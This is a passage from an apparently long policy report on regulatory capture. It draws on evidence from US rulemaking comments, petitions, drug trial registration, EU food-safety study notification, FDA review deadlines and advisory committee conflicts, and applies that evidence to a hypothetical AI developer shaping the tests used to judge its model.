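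The statistics support the prediction that firms concentrate their effort on the pre-proposal stage, at least when a rule is technical. Their influence is probably concentrated there too, but the evidence for this is weaker and consists mainly of Yackee's 19 rules, the drop in proposals that Acs and Coglianese found, and interviews with participants. Nobody has measured the influence of early contacts and later comments on the same large set of rules. Stricter controls on early contact would also have a drawback because, as Yackee notes, a duty to record every conversation could discourage officials from seeking information they need.

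### Petitions as a way onto the agenda

American law lets anyone petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. The agency has to answer within a reasonable time and give reasons if it refuses, and the petitioner can challenge a refusal in court. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that EPA had wrongly denied a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, and the agency later regulated them.

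Walters (2019), in *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda*, tested how often petitions for rules succeed, using all 290 that three agencies received between 2000 and 2016. The agencies regulate consumer products, meat and poultry, and vehicle safety. By the end of the study, they had answered 175 petitions and granted 63 of those. The table shows the results by type of petitioner, with the number granted calculated from Walters's percentages.

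| Petitioner | Petitions filed | Answered | Granted | Granted as a share of those filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry associations | 72 | 42 | 22 | 31% |
| Single businesses | 98 | 68 | 23 | 23% |
| Public-interest groups | 78 | 35 | 12 | 15% |
| Individuals | 41 | 30 | 6 | 15% |

Petitions from industry associations were twice as successful as those from public-interest groups, but the two groups asked for different things. Almost half of business petitions were for technical changes, and more than four-fifths were to amend an existing rule. Car makers, for example, asked the vehicle safety agency to update its crash-test list of child seats, which included some that manufacturers no longer made. Among public-interest petitions, 94 per cent were for technical or substantive changes that would add to or strengthen regulation, and most were for a new section of the rules.

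Walters concludes that agencies prefer small improvements to ambitious ones, regardless of who asks, and that this preference helps businesses without amounting to capture. His figures fit that account well, though they cannot rule out favouritism. Single businesses did no better than industry associations. Agencies granted about 42 per cent of the deregulatory requests they answered from single businesses, and 26 per cent of the requests for more regulation. If agencies had been helping firms against their competitors, single businesses should have done better than associations, and their requests for more regulation should have done better than their requests for less.

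In the setter model, a right to petition breaks the firm's monopoly on proposals but leaves the agency free to stall. More than half of the petitions from public-interest groups had received no answer when the study ended. One group asked EPA to ban a pesticide linked to brain damage in children, and a court called the agency's delay of nearly nine years "egregious". A petition to add a practice network to an AI model's tests would be little use if the answer came years after the release. The agency would need a short deadline for answering and a duty to explain why it had rejected a proposed test.

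### Wealth, expertise and borrowed voices

Businesses may do well in the comment process because they can afford better comments. The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* describes a study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues of more than 260,000 comments on financial regulations after the 2008 crisis. The regulations came from seven agencies carrying out the Dodd-Frank Act, a major reform of American banking. Wealthier organisations commented more often, and agencies were more likely to use text from their comments.

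Companies worth more than $10 billion used around 1,000 technical terms in their comments, while smaller companies averaged 100. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more of the comment's words appearing in the final rule. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that money buys technical and legal sophistication, which then appears to help companies get rules changed. They suggest legal help or subsidies for organisations with fewer resources.

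Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, examined comments from members of Congress on Securities and Exchange Commission rules between 2010 and 2022. The commission was no more likely to respond to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to other members, and it responded more to better comments. This is encouraging for anyone who wants expertise to count for more than power, and an agency that rewards well-argued comments is doing what the law intends. But it also makes the unequal supply of expertise more important, because the rich can afford more well-argued comments.

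*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes a huge gap between individuals, who tend to send mass comments with little new information, and organised groups, which tend to send very long comments that may be meant for later lawsuits. *Policy Influence* found little evidence that public pressure campaigns directly make lobbying more successful. One possible explanation is that groups run campaigns when they already expect to win or lose. Comment counts are easy to inflate, as the fake comments on net neutrality showed.

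The variety of supporters may matter more. Maraam Dwidar found that agencies were especially likely to change rules in response to coalitions that included different kinds of organisations, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. The agencies' response is reasonable if the organisations reached the same view independently.

Corporate funding can undermine nonprofits' independence. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues used tax filings to match grants from large companies' charitable foundations with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2015. Soon after receiving a grant, a nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as its donor. Its comments also resembled the donor's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a firm's recent grantees commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer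 to the firm's comments.

A firm may give money to charities that already agree with it, and a grant may help a charity say what it would have said anyway. The timing suggests that the money has some effect, but it doesn't show that charities changed their minds. Either way, officials may treat two comments as independent when one commenter has paid the other. Funding disclosure is most likely to help here, because the tie is otherwise hard to trace.

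### Hearing without changing

In *Failure to Capture*, Scheffler (2020) argues that the literature provides little information about how far businesses get the regulation they want. He studied a 2015 Department of Transportation rule on railway tank cars and found several limits on what businesses could achieve. He concludes that businesses do not routinely come close to systematic control of rulemaking, and warns that some proposed reforms could increase their influence.

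We cannot tell from one rule how often such limits hold, but Scheffler is right that the size of changes matters. If Arden's commission lowered the danger threshold from 60 per cent to 58, required an extra page of documentation and dropped the practice network, a coder would count two changes that strengthen the rule and one that weakens it, even though dropping the network matters far more than the other two. Similarly, the EPA finding that 83 per cent of changes weakened the rules does not measure how much more pollution they allowed.

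In some cases of apparent influence, agencies may also have only acknowledged a comment. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to protect themselves in court while keeping control of the policy.

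Love's finding is a problem for any study that treats citation as a response, as Kinnard's does. It may also weaken the evidence from shared wording, because an agency can repeat a firm's argument in order to reject it. But about a third of the citations in Love's study did come with a change. The finding also concerns only comments on published proposals, so it is compatible with strong influence before publication.

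### Who supplies evidence on AI

Tran and colleagues studied comments on AI policy in 40 federal dockets from ten agencies. The dockets included requests for information and possible regulations, and each had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. After removing very short comments, mass campaigns and extra attachments, the researchers had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract citations from them, tested it on documents they had annotated by hand, and compared how much evidence different kinds of commenters supplied.

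Comments from businesses contained fewer citations than those from any other kind of organisation. At equal length, comments from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, comments from civil society organisations had 2.3 times as many, and comments from trade associations, which often speak for businesses, had 1.7 times as many. The gap was largest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites.

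Tran and colleagues conclude that their data give little support to the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. The finding counts against the idea that firms overwhelm officials with research papers. But it is a weaker test of Wagner's theory, because she is concerned with the total amount of material, and Tran and colleagues hold length constant. Suppose Arden files 300 pages with 100 citations and a charity files ten pages with eight. The charity cites more per page, but the commission still has 30 times as much to read from Arden. Businesses were also the largest group of commenters, with 709 comments.

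When businesses cited their own research, 64.1 per cent of the citations were to preprints, which have not yet passed peer review. The figure was 48.6 per cent for civil society organisations and 38.5 per cent for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 self-citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a pattern for further study.

AI researchers routinely publish preprints, so citing one isn't a sign of bad faith. Preprints made up 42 per cent of all research citations in the sample, with no reliable difference between types of commenter. Businesses were also not unusually likely to cite themselves. When citing research, universities cited their own much more often than businesses did, and 38 organisations of various kinds accounted for more than half of all self-citations, including those to websites. Officials who rely on a firm's own research will therefore often have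 to check it themselves or find someone else who can.

None of these figures measures influence. Evidence has influence only if an official reads it, believes it and changes a decision because of it. Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this happened, because many of the dockets had not produced a regulation. In a survey they cite, former EPA officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, but this does not show that they acted on them.

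A short comment with no citations can be a sign of the commenter's success. Yackee notes that groups often file a brief comment just to support what an agency already plans to do, partly to keep the right to sue if the plan changes. If Arden's test is already in the commission's draft, Arden can endorse it in two pages without citing anything. A university might file 40 pages with 90 citations in favour of the practice network, and the commission might discuss that evidence respectfully and still keep the 200 questions. Arden would have had all the influence even though the university supplied nearly all the evidence. A researcher would need to know what the draft looked like before Arden's first meeting with the commission to detect this.

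## Before-and-after studies of disclosure rules and review deadlines

When a government changes a procedure on a known date, researchers can compare outcomes before and after the change. This natural experiment can give stronger evidence of cause and effect than counting comments does, although other things often change at about the same time. Drug and food regulation has had several such changes, and it resembles AI in that the company seeking approval usually runs or pays for the tests of its own product.

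### How sponsors affect results

Researchers have long known that drug studies tend to favour their sponsors. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* summarises a 2017 review of 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by funding source. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the independent studies of a drug were positive, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones were. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

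The usual checks on a trial's quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on random assignment, follow-up and selective reporting, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But even in a well-run trial, the sponsor can choose a question that favors its product. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports that the reviewers included the framing of questions in their list of ways a sponsor can influence a study. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival, or measure a blood test result instead of survival.

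Some of the difference may also reflect companies' good judgement, if they pay for trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work. That explains less well why conclusions matched the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies.

Food research shows a similar pattern. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of studies of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Among the intervention studies, which tested a drink's effects directly, none of the 16 funded only by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed or no industry funding.

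Academic co-authors do not necessarily make a trial much more independent of its sponsor. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data in only one trial without help from the sponsor or a company it had hired.

### Fixing the measure before the data exist

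Trial registration removes one of these freedoms. Researchers enter a trial in a public database and declare its primary outcome, the main measure by which they will judge the treatment. Suppose a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work on any one measure, and researchers record ten unrelated measures. The drug then has a 40 per cent chance of appearing to work on at least one, and researchers who can choose the main measure afterwards can report that success as the trial's result. Requiring them to choose it beforehand keeps the chance of a false result at 5 per cent.

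Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a public body, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8 per cent). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

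Among the later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to make those measures primary outcomes, the share of positive trials might have been about the same as before 2000. This is the best evidence that registration itself made a difference.

Kaplan and Irvin tested other explanations. About 60 per cent of trials in each period used a placebo, so researchers had not switched to tougher comparisons. Unpublished failures are also an unlikely explanation, because most trials of this size are published. But ordinary heart care had improved, making it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more closely involved in running trials. Because registration and the later period coincide exactly, the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of everything else that changed, and Kaplan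 and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop.

The timing raises a further doubt. In 1997, Congress passed the law that created the registry. According to the start dates Kaplan and Irvin list, 12 of the 25 later trials had already begun by then. Their researchers could have registered them before seeing the results, but not before designing them. For about half of the sample, registration was therefore a weaker commitment than one made at the outset.

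The public funding also limits what these trials show about firms. Companies partly sponsored or donated drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, but the main funder was a public institute with no product to sell. Registration might matter more for a company, which gains more from choosing an outcome that makes its product look good. But a company could also adapt by registering an outcome it is confident of meeting.

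Later data suggest that most sponsored trials still favour the sponsor's product. Of the 409 industry-sponsored trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 89 per cent did so. The share was 92 per cent when industry was the only funder and 80 per cent when it shared the cost. Trials with a public protocol, the full plan of the study, were no less likely to favour the sponsor than those without one. Doctors probably cite successful treatments more, so these figures overstate how often sponsored trials in general succeed. By comparison, only 33 of the 120 very large trials in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant benefit on the primary outcome.

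Registration would stop Arden from running ten tests and presenting the most flattering one as the test it had planned, but Arden could still register the 200 questions.

### Notifying food-safety studies in advance

The European Union has gone further in food law. More than a million people signed a petition asking the EU, among other things, to base its pesticide approvals on published studies commissioned by public authorities instead of by industry. The EU kept company-funded studies but added controls in the Transparency Regulation (Regulation 2019/1381), which has applied since March 2021. It covers products that need a safety assessment before sale, such as pesticides, food additives and genetically modified crops.

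A company that plans a study to support an application must first notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of the study's title, scope, laboratory and planned dates. The laboratory must also notify EFSA, so officials can compare the two lists. If the company submits a study it never told EFSA about, or leaves out one it did, the application is invalid unless the company has a good reason. Applying again normally adds a six-month wait. EFSA publishes the studies in valid applications, except for confidential parts, and asks outsiders whether other relevant data exist.

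The reasoning about Arden's missing tenth result depends on the commission knowing how many tests Arden had run. Officials can get that number from a list made before the tests begin, and the delay gives the company a reason to keep the list complete. A company could still run informal trials first and notify officials only of the studies it expects to go well.

The regulation's strongest requirements apply when a company wants to renew an existing approval. The company must tell EFSA which new studies it plans to perform and how. EFSA then consults the public on the study designs and advises the company. The advice isn't binding, but outsiders can object to a study's design before anyone has spent money on it. A security researcher with the same right could have proposed the practice network before Arden ran its questions.

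The rule's effect is hard to measure. EFSA (2026) calls an external evaluation of the agency an important opportunity for reflection, but evaluating a whole agency is different from isolating the effect of one rule. Older applications contained only what companies chose to submit, so there is no reliable count of the studies they held back. The rule also applied to all new applicants at once, so there is no comparison group. The case for the rule therefore rests mainly on its design. An evaluator could learn more by counting the notified studies that later go missing and recording the reasons companies give.

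### Publishing payments to doctors

American drug and device companies must report most payments and gifts to doctors, and the government has published these reports in a database called Open Payments since 2014. In a 2016 study, Colette DeJong and colleagues matched the database's early records with the prescriptions of almost 280,000 doctors. Doctors who had accepted even one meal, usually worth less than $20, from a company promoting a drug prescribed that drug more often than doctors who had not. Companies may invite doctors who already like their products, so the meals may not have caused the difference.

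The match shows what a public database can reveal, but not whether publishing payments changes prescribing. Earlier state laws test that better. Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues found in 2012 that disclosure laws in Maine and West Virginia had little or no effect on whether doctors chose branded or generic drugs. *Let the Sunshine In* (2020), by Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda, compared doctors in Massachusetts with doctors just across the state border. It found that prescriptions fell in all three classes of drugs studied after Massachusetts required disclosure. The state restricted gifts at about the same time, so those restrictions may explain part of the drop.

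Guo and colleagues thought that doctors had begun to watch their own behaviour. Pressure from patients is a less likely explanation, because only about 5 per cent of respondents to a 2017 national survey by Pham-Kanter and colleagues knew whether their own doctor had received payments. Disclosure can apparently change the behaviour of the person who takes the money even when the intended audience ignores the disclosure, although experiments on readers test more directly how an audience uses disclosures.

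### Publishing the regulator's reasons

Disclosure rules can also cover the regulator's side of a decision. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems. For many years the FDA usually released these letters only if it later approved the drug, so the company could give its own account of a rejection. In a 2015 study, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 letters with the companies' announcements. The announcements matched only about 14 per cent of the statements in the letters, and some companies announced nothing.

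In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters in a central database. Hollan (2025) reported in *FDA Publishes More Than 200 Complete Response Letters* that the agency's leaders said companies had misled people about the reasons for its decisions. But Eglovitch (2025) noted in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that all the letters concerned drugs the FDA had later approved, and Wicks and Butler (2025) wrote in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that the vast majority were already public. The database made the letters easier to find but revealed little new information.

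In the second and more important step, in September, the FDA released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly. According to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA to publish in real time all Complete Response Letters*, the agency removes confidential commercial information before publishing the letters, and releases those on abandoned applications in batches. One lawyer told RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, that the practice may break the FDA's own disclosure rules. *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law And Tradition* (2025), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, also criticises it.

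Researchers could now repeat Lurie's comparison to see whether companies describe rejections more accurately. The letters also show other applicants and outside experts which evidence the FDA considered inadequate, so a company has less control over what people believe the standard is. Each letter comes too late to change the tests in the application it rejects, but it may affect those in the next application. A regulator that doesn't have to approve anything would have no rejection letters to publish.

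### Approvals just before a deadline

In the early 1990s, patients and drug companies complained that the FDA took too long to review drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted target decision times of six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later cut to ten, for most others. No law requires the FDA to meet these targets, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes, but missing too many could put the fees at risk. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

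The targets also changed the timing of approvals. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month target, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the rate fell sharply after the deadline. Before the law, there was no such surge at six months. When Congress renewed the programme in 1997 and the target for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the surge moved with it. This is strong evidence that the target caused the surge, because few other causes would have moved it to the new deadline.

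The claim that hurried approvals were also less safe has been much more controversial. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before the deadline had more safety problems later, measured by withdrawals from the market and new black-box warnings, the most serious kind on a drug label. The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official also said that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline.

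Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said that the FDA's records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near the deadline, 15 per cent later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. The original figures were 14 and 3 per cent. The corrected percentages correspond to only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few coding errors could change the result considerably. The FDA official's remark is also hard to reconcile with a sample in which only 28 per cent of drugs counted as near the deadline, which suggests that the two sides classified approvals differently.

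The 2012 study covered more drugs and controlled for more factors, including the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and whether it had priority review. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had about three times the odds of a new black-box warning and seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal, though the withdrawal estimate is very imprecise. This study wasn't randomized either, so difficult cases may have reached the deadline because they took longer to review.

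FDA economists have published results that seem to conflict with this. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, by Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), concluded that most of the easily measured information from a review does not predict serious problems later. Neither result rules out a deadline effect. The new fees also paid for more reviewers, which could have improved the average review while the deadlines made some decisions worse.

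The timing of approvals makes haste a more plausible cause. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that American drug approvals rise at the end of each month and in December, which has 15 per cent of the year's total, compared with the 8 per cent expected from an even spread. Approvals in Europe and Asia show similar surges, though regulators' formal targets differ. Drugs approved in these periods had more reported harms, including hospitalisations and deaths. They did not look more complex than other drugs, and companies had not timed their applications to reach reviewers in December.

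Reports of side effects are a rough measure, partly because popular drugs attract more of them. Cohen and colleagues also could not observe how patients benefited from getting drugs sooner, so they leave open whether hurried review does more harm than good. If a regulator is generally too cautious, some haste could help, but there would be little reason to limit it to drugs that happen to reach a decision in December.

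### How a clock sets the reviewer's agenda

A deadline forces reviewers to choose what to leave out. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA was significantly less likely to send a drug to an outside advisory committee once it had deadlines. Staff told government inspectors that they rushed to finish drug labels, which carry the warnings and instructions that doctors rely on. Outside consultation and labeling both tend to come late in a review, so they get less time when earlier work overruns. There is weaker evidence that drugs approved right at the deadline got even less outside advice, since only one of two statistical models clearly supported this.

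Cohen and colleagues suggest that rushed reviewers lean towards approving drugs rather than rejecting them because people notice the number of approvals immediately, while side effects may take years to appear. Companies and patient groups also tend to press for approval.

A short review deadline can favour the applicant's measures without anyone intending it. Suppose the commission has 30 days to review Arden's model, the most that Executive Order 14409 asks of American developers. Checking the 200 questions takes reviewers five days and reading the test logs takes ten. Building the practice network would take 40, so a sensible team skips it. The commission has again judged the model by Arden's test, this time even though it had considered the alternative and not rejected it. Sixty days would be enough for all three jobs. Thirty would also be enough if the commission had built the network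 before Arden applied, because the test itself takes only a day.

The outcome also depends on what reviewers can do when time runs out. Carpenter and colleagues note that when the FDA rejects a drug just before the deadline, it often returns the work to the company. The FDA can therefore meet its target without approving a drug it has doubts about, an option reviewers don't have when release is the default.

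## The record of expert committees and independent reviewers

Drug review deadlines made the FDA less likely to consult outside experts. How much that matters depends on how often those experts change anything. The FDA's drug advisory committees and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which advises EPA, are standing US panels with long public records. Two other cases involve outside checks of specific analyses. The Health Effects Institute re-examined a famous air pollution study, and university groups review drug companies' submissions to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which medicines the health service in England should pay for.

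| Reviewers | Who picks them | Who writes the questions | What they see | Whether the agency must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug committees | The FDA | The FDA | Briefing papers from the company and from FDA staff | No |
| EPA's clean air committee | The head of EPA | EPA staff, though members can raise other issues | EPA's draft summaries of published research | Yes, EPA must explain important departures |
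| Health Effects Institute's reanalysis team | The institute | The institute's expert panel | The original study's raw data | No |
| NICE's university groups | A public research funder | NICE, after consulting companies, doctors and patients | The company's full submission, including its economic model | NICE explains its choices in published guidance |

### How an FDA committee works

The FDA decides most drug applications without a committee. It convenes one mainly for an important new type of drug or a hard decision, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Most members are doctors and researchers, but one represents patients and another represents consumers. Before the meeting, members report their investments, consulting work and research contracts to the FDA, and an official reads out the relevant ties at the start. The company and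 the FDA's own reviewers present their evidence, members of the public speak, and the committee then discusses and votes on the FDA's questions.

The FDA can also appoint people for a single meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions* found that temporary members held half of the voting seats at 88 meetings between 2017 and 2021. There is little sign that the agency used these appointments to pack panels, though they would make it easy to do so. The FDA's later action matched the temporary members' majority in 87.5 per cent of meetings and the permanent members' majority in 80.7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

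The company has no vote, but it can reach the panel through speakers at the public session. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found 47 instances of a drug's sponsor flying in a public speaker. In at least 32 instances, a patient group that testified had received money from a company with a stake in the discussion.

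### Financial ties and votes

Lurie and colleagues found that at least one voting participant declared a financial conflict at 73 per cent of the FDA advisory committee meetings they studied, and that the agency seldom excluded anyone. The study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over poor disclosure, but its findings about votes were modest. Removing everyone with a tie to the drug's maker or a competitor would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have reversed any vote.

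Financial ties can matter more when a vote is close. In 2005, just after the study period, a committee considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Lurie and colleagues report that members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

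Lurie's team could test the effect of a tie to the sponsor itself in only 11 meetings. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) analysed almost 16,000 votes from 1997 to 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, members with a financial interest only in the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, and members who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor had about five times the odds. If 60 per cent of members without ties would support a drug, these figures imply support from about 69 per cent of the members with a financial interest and 88 per cent of the advisory board members.

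Advisers with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no detectable bias. Someone who works for several companies may depend less on any one of them. Or a company may recruit advisers who already think well of its drug, so the tie reflects their opinion but didn't cause it. Under either explanation, an agency that wants a balanced panel has reason to bar advisers with ties only to the sponsor from voting.

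These effects are small, which helps explain why conflicts rarely decided a vote. Suppose two members of a 13-person panel have ties only to the sponsor, and each is 69 per cent likely to vote yes instead of 60 per cent. The sponsor gains about 0.2 votes on average. It would gain far more by influencing the wording of the question, because that affects all 13 members.

The FDA's conflict rules also miss indirect ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 per cent of these meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received drug company money that year. At 11 per cent, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. Representatives often did not disclose these affiliations at the meeting, and no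 procedure informs the public of the groups' donors, so the researchers had to look them up in annual reports and on websites. Kanter and Mankowitz did not measure whether the ties affected votes.

### How often the FDA follows the advice

Expert committees regularly vote against companies. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) reviewed 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. The committees opposed approval in 66 of 219 votes on new drugs. A year later, the FDA had not approved 58 of those 66.

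Excluding votes that a later meeting had replaced, the FDA had by late 2022 acted in line with 97 per cent of committee votes for a new drug and 67 per cent of votes against. Much of the gap comes from drugs that the FDA approved later, when companies may have supplied new evidence. Half of the drugs approved after a negative vote were approved more than 700 days later. But the FDA usually approved such drugs without asking the committee about any new evidence.

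High agreement does not show that committees influence the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues note that the advisers may be predicting the FDA's decision, or that the FDA may organise a meeting to favour the decision it wants. The wording of the questions varied a lot, even when the underlying decision was the same. For two cancer drugs, the FDA asked whether it should delay approval until trial results arrived. The advisers voted to wait, but the FDA approved both drugs without waiting.

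Researchers could test whether committees persuade the FDA or only predict its decisions by recording what FDA staff recommended before each meeting and looking at cases in which the committee disagreed with them. Most studies count how often the committee's vote matches the final decision, which is a much weaker test.

The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not convening its advisory committees. The number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, although the agency followed the committees' advice about as often as before.

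### Aducanumab

The FDA's 2021 approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, is the best-known case of the agency overriding a committee. Biogen had stopped two large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. With more data, one trial seemed to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, but the other still showed no benefit.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the favourable trial, viewed without regard to the unfavourable one, was strong evidence that the drug worked. This wording helped Biogen, since the unfavourable trial was the main reason for doubt. The FDA and Biogen had also written a joint briefing document, although committees normally get separate ones. Yet only one member voted yes, while eight voted no and two were uncertain. On a later question, whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence of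 effectiveness, nobody voted yes. The members had a critical review by an FDA statistician, which probably made the framing easier to resist.

The FDA then approved the drug in June 2021 on a different basis, accelerated approval, which lets the agency rely on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The agency used the drug's ability to clear amyloid plaques from the brain, but had never asked the committee to vote on whether clearing plaques met that standard. Three committee members resigned in protest, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues.

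The committee's public vote may still have had some effect. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, covered the drug only for patients in clinical trials, and Biogen gave up on the drug in 2024. But the vote did not stop the approval, because the agency could change the measure afterwards. In Arden's case, a panel might reject the 200 questions as a test of danger, and the commission might then approve the model based on some other score. A rule that any new measure must go back to the panel would prevent this, but it would require another meeting.

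### New members and new answers in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the FDA said it would restrict employees of the companies it regulates from serving on its advisory committees. One expert called this "an announcement of nothing" because it was so close to existing policy (Karins and Osman 2025, *In Vague Announcement, FDA Says It Will Cut Ad Comm Conflicts*).

That September George Tidmarsh, then the head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to stop holding meetings on individual drugs. He argued that they took a lot of work and were redundant now that the FDA was publishing its rejection letters. Lurie replied that outsiders can comment at a meeting before the FDA decides, whereas a letter explains a decision it has already made. Tidmarsh did want committees to consider general questions, such as which outcomes to measure in trials for a particular disease. This has some merit,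 since experts could agree on the measure before a company commits to one. They would still need to check how each company had applied it.

The FDA held only seven committee meetings in 2025 and went against the vote in three cases, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs after negative votes and rejected one after a positive vote. Between 2020 and 2024 it went against 16 per cent of votes. At that rate, it would go against three or more votes in seven about 9 per cent of the time, so these numbers are only weak evidence of a change in attitude.

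Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, also convened "expert panels" outside the committee system. KFF Health News reported that he picked scientists who shared his views on hormone therapy and antidepressants. Diana Zuckerman, who leads the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit, said the public had no chance to review or comment on the materials for the hormone panel. Under committee rules, members must deliberate in public and officials must vet them for bias.

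Meetings on individual products resumed in 2026. In July, the FDA's committee on compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, considered seven peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness clinics sell for healing and anti-ageing. Earlier committees, made up mostly of university experts, had voted against all of a series of peptide ingredients. The new committee had more than half a dozen members who ran peptide clinics, online businesses or pharmacies, according to ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026). RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff raised concerns internally about these conflicts of interest.

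FDA staff advised against the peptide BPC-157 after finding only one trial of it for ulcerative colitis, the bowel disease under discussion. The trial's 46 participants received it as an enema, not as the injection that clinics sell. The FDA's advisory committee voted eight to six in its favour, with one abstention. Most of the yes votes came from members who represented or advised telehealth companies, according to Semuels (2026) in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*. By the end of the two-day meeting, the committee had narrowly backed six of the seven peptides, according to ABC News' *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides* (2026).

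The change in membership is the most likely reason for the change in advice, though demand for peptides had also grown. Several members argued that patients were already buying peptides from unregulated sellers and that pharmacies would be safer. That argument is reasonable and might have persuaded an academic panel too. The vote does not bind the FDA, which must still complete public rulemaking to add the peptides to the list. In this case, following the committee would move the agency towards the industry's position and away from that of its own scientists.

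### EPA's clean air committee

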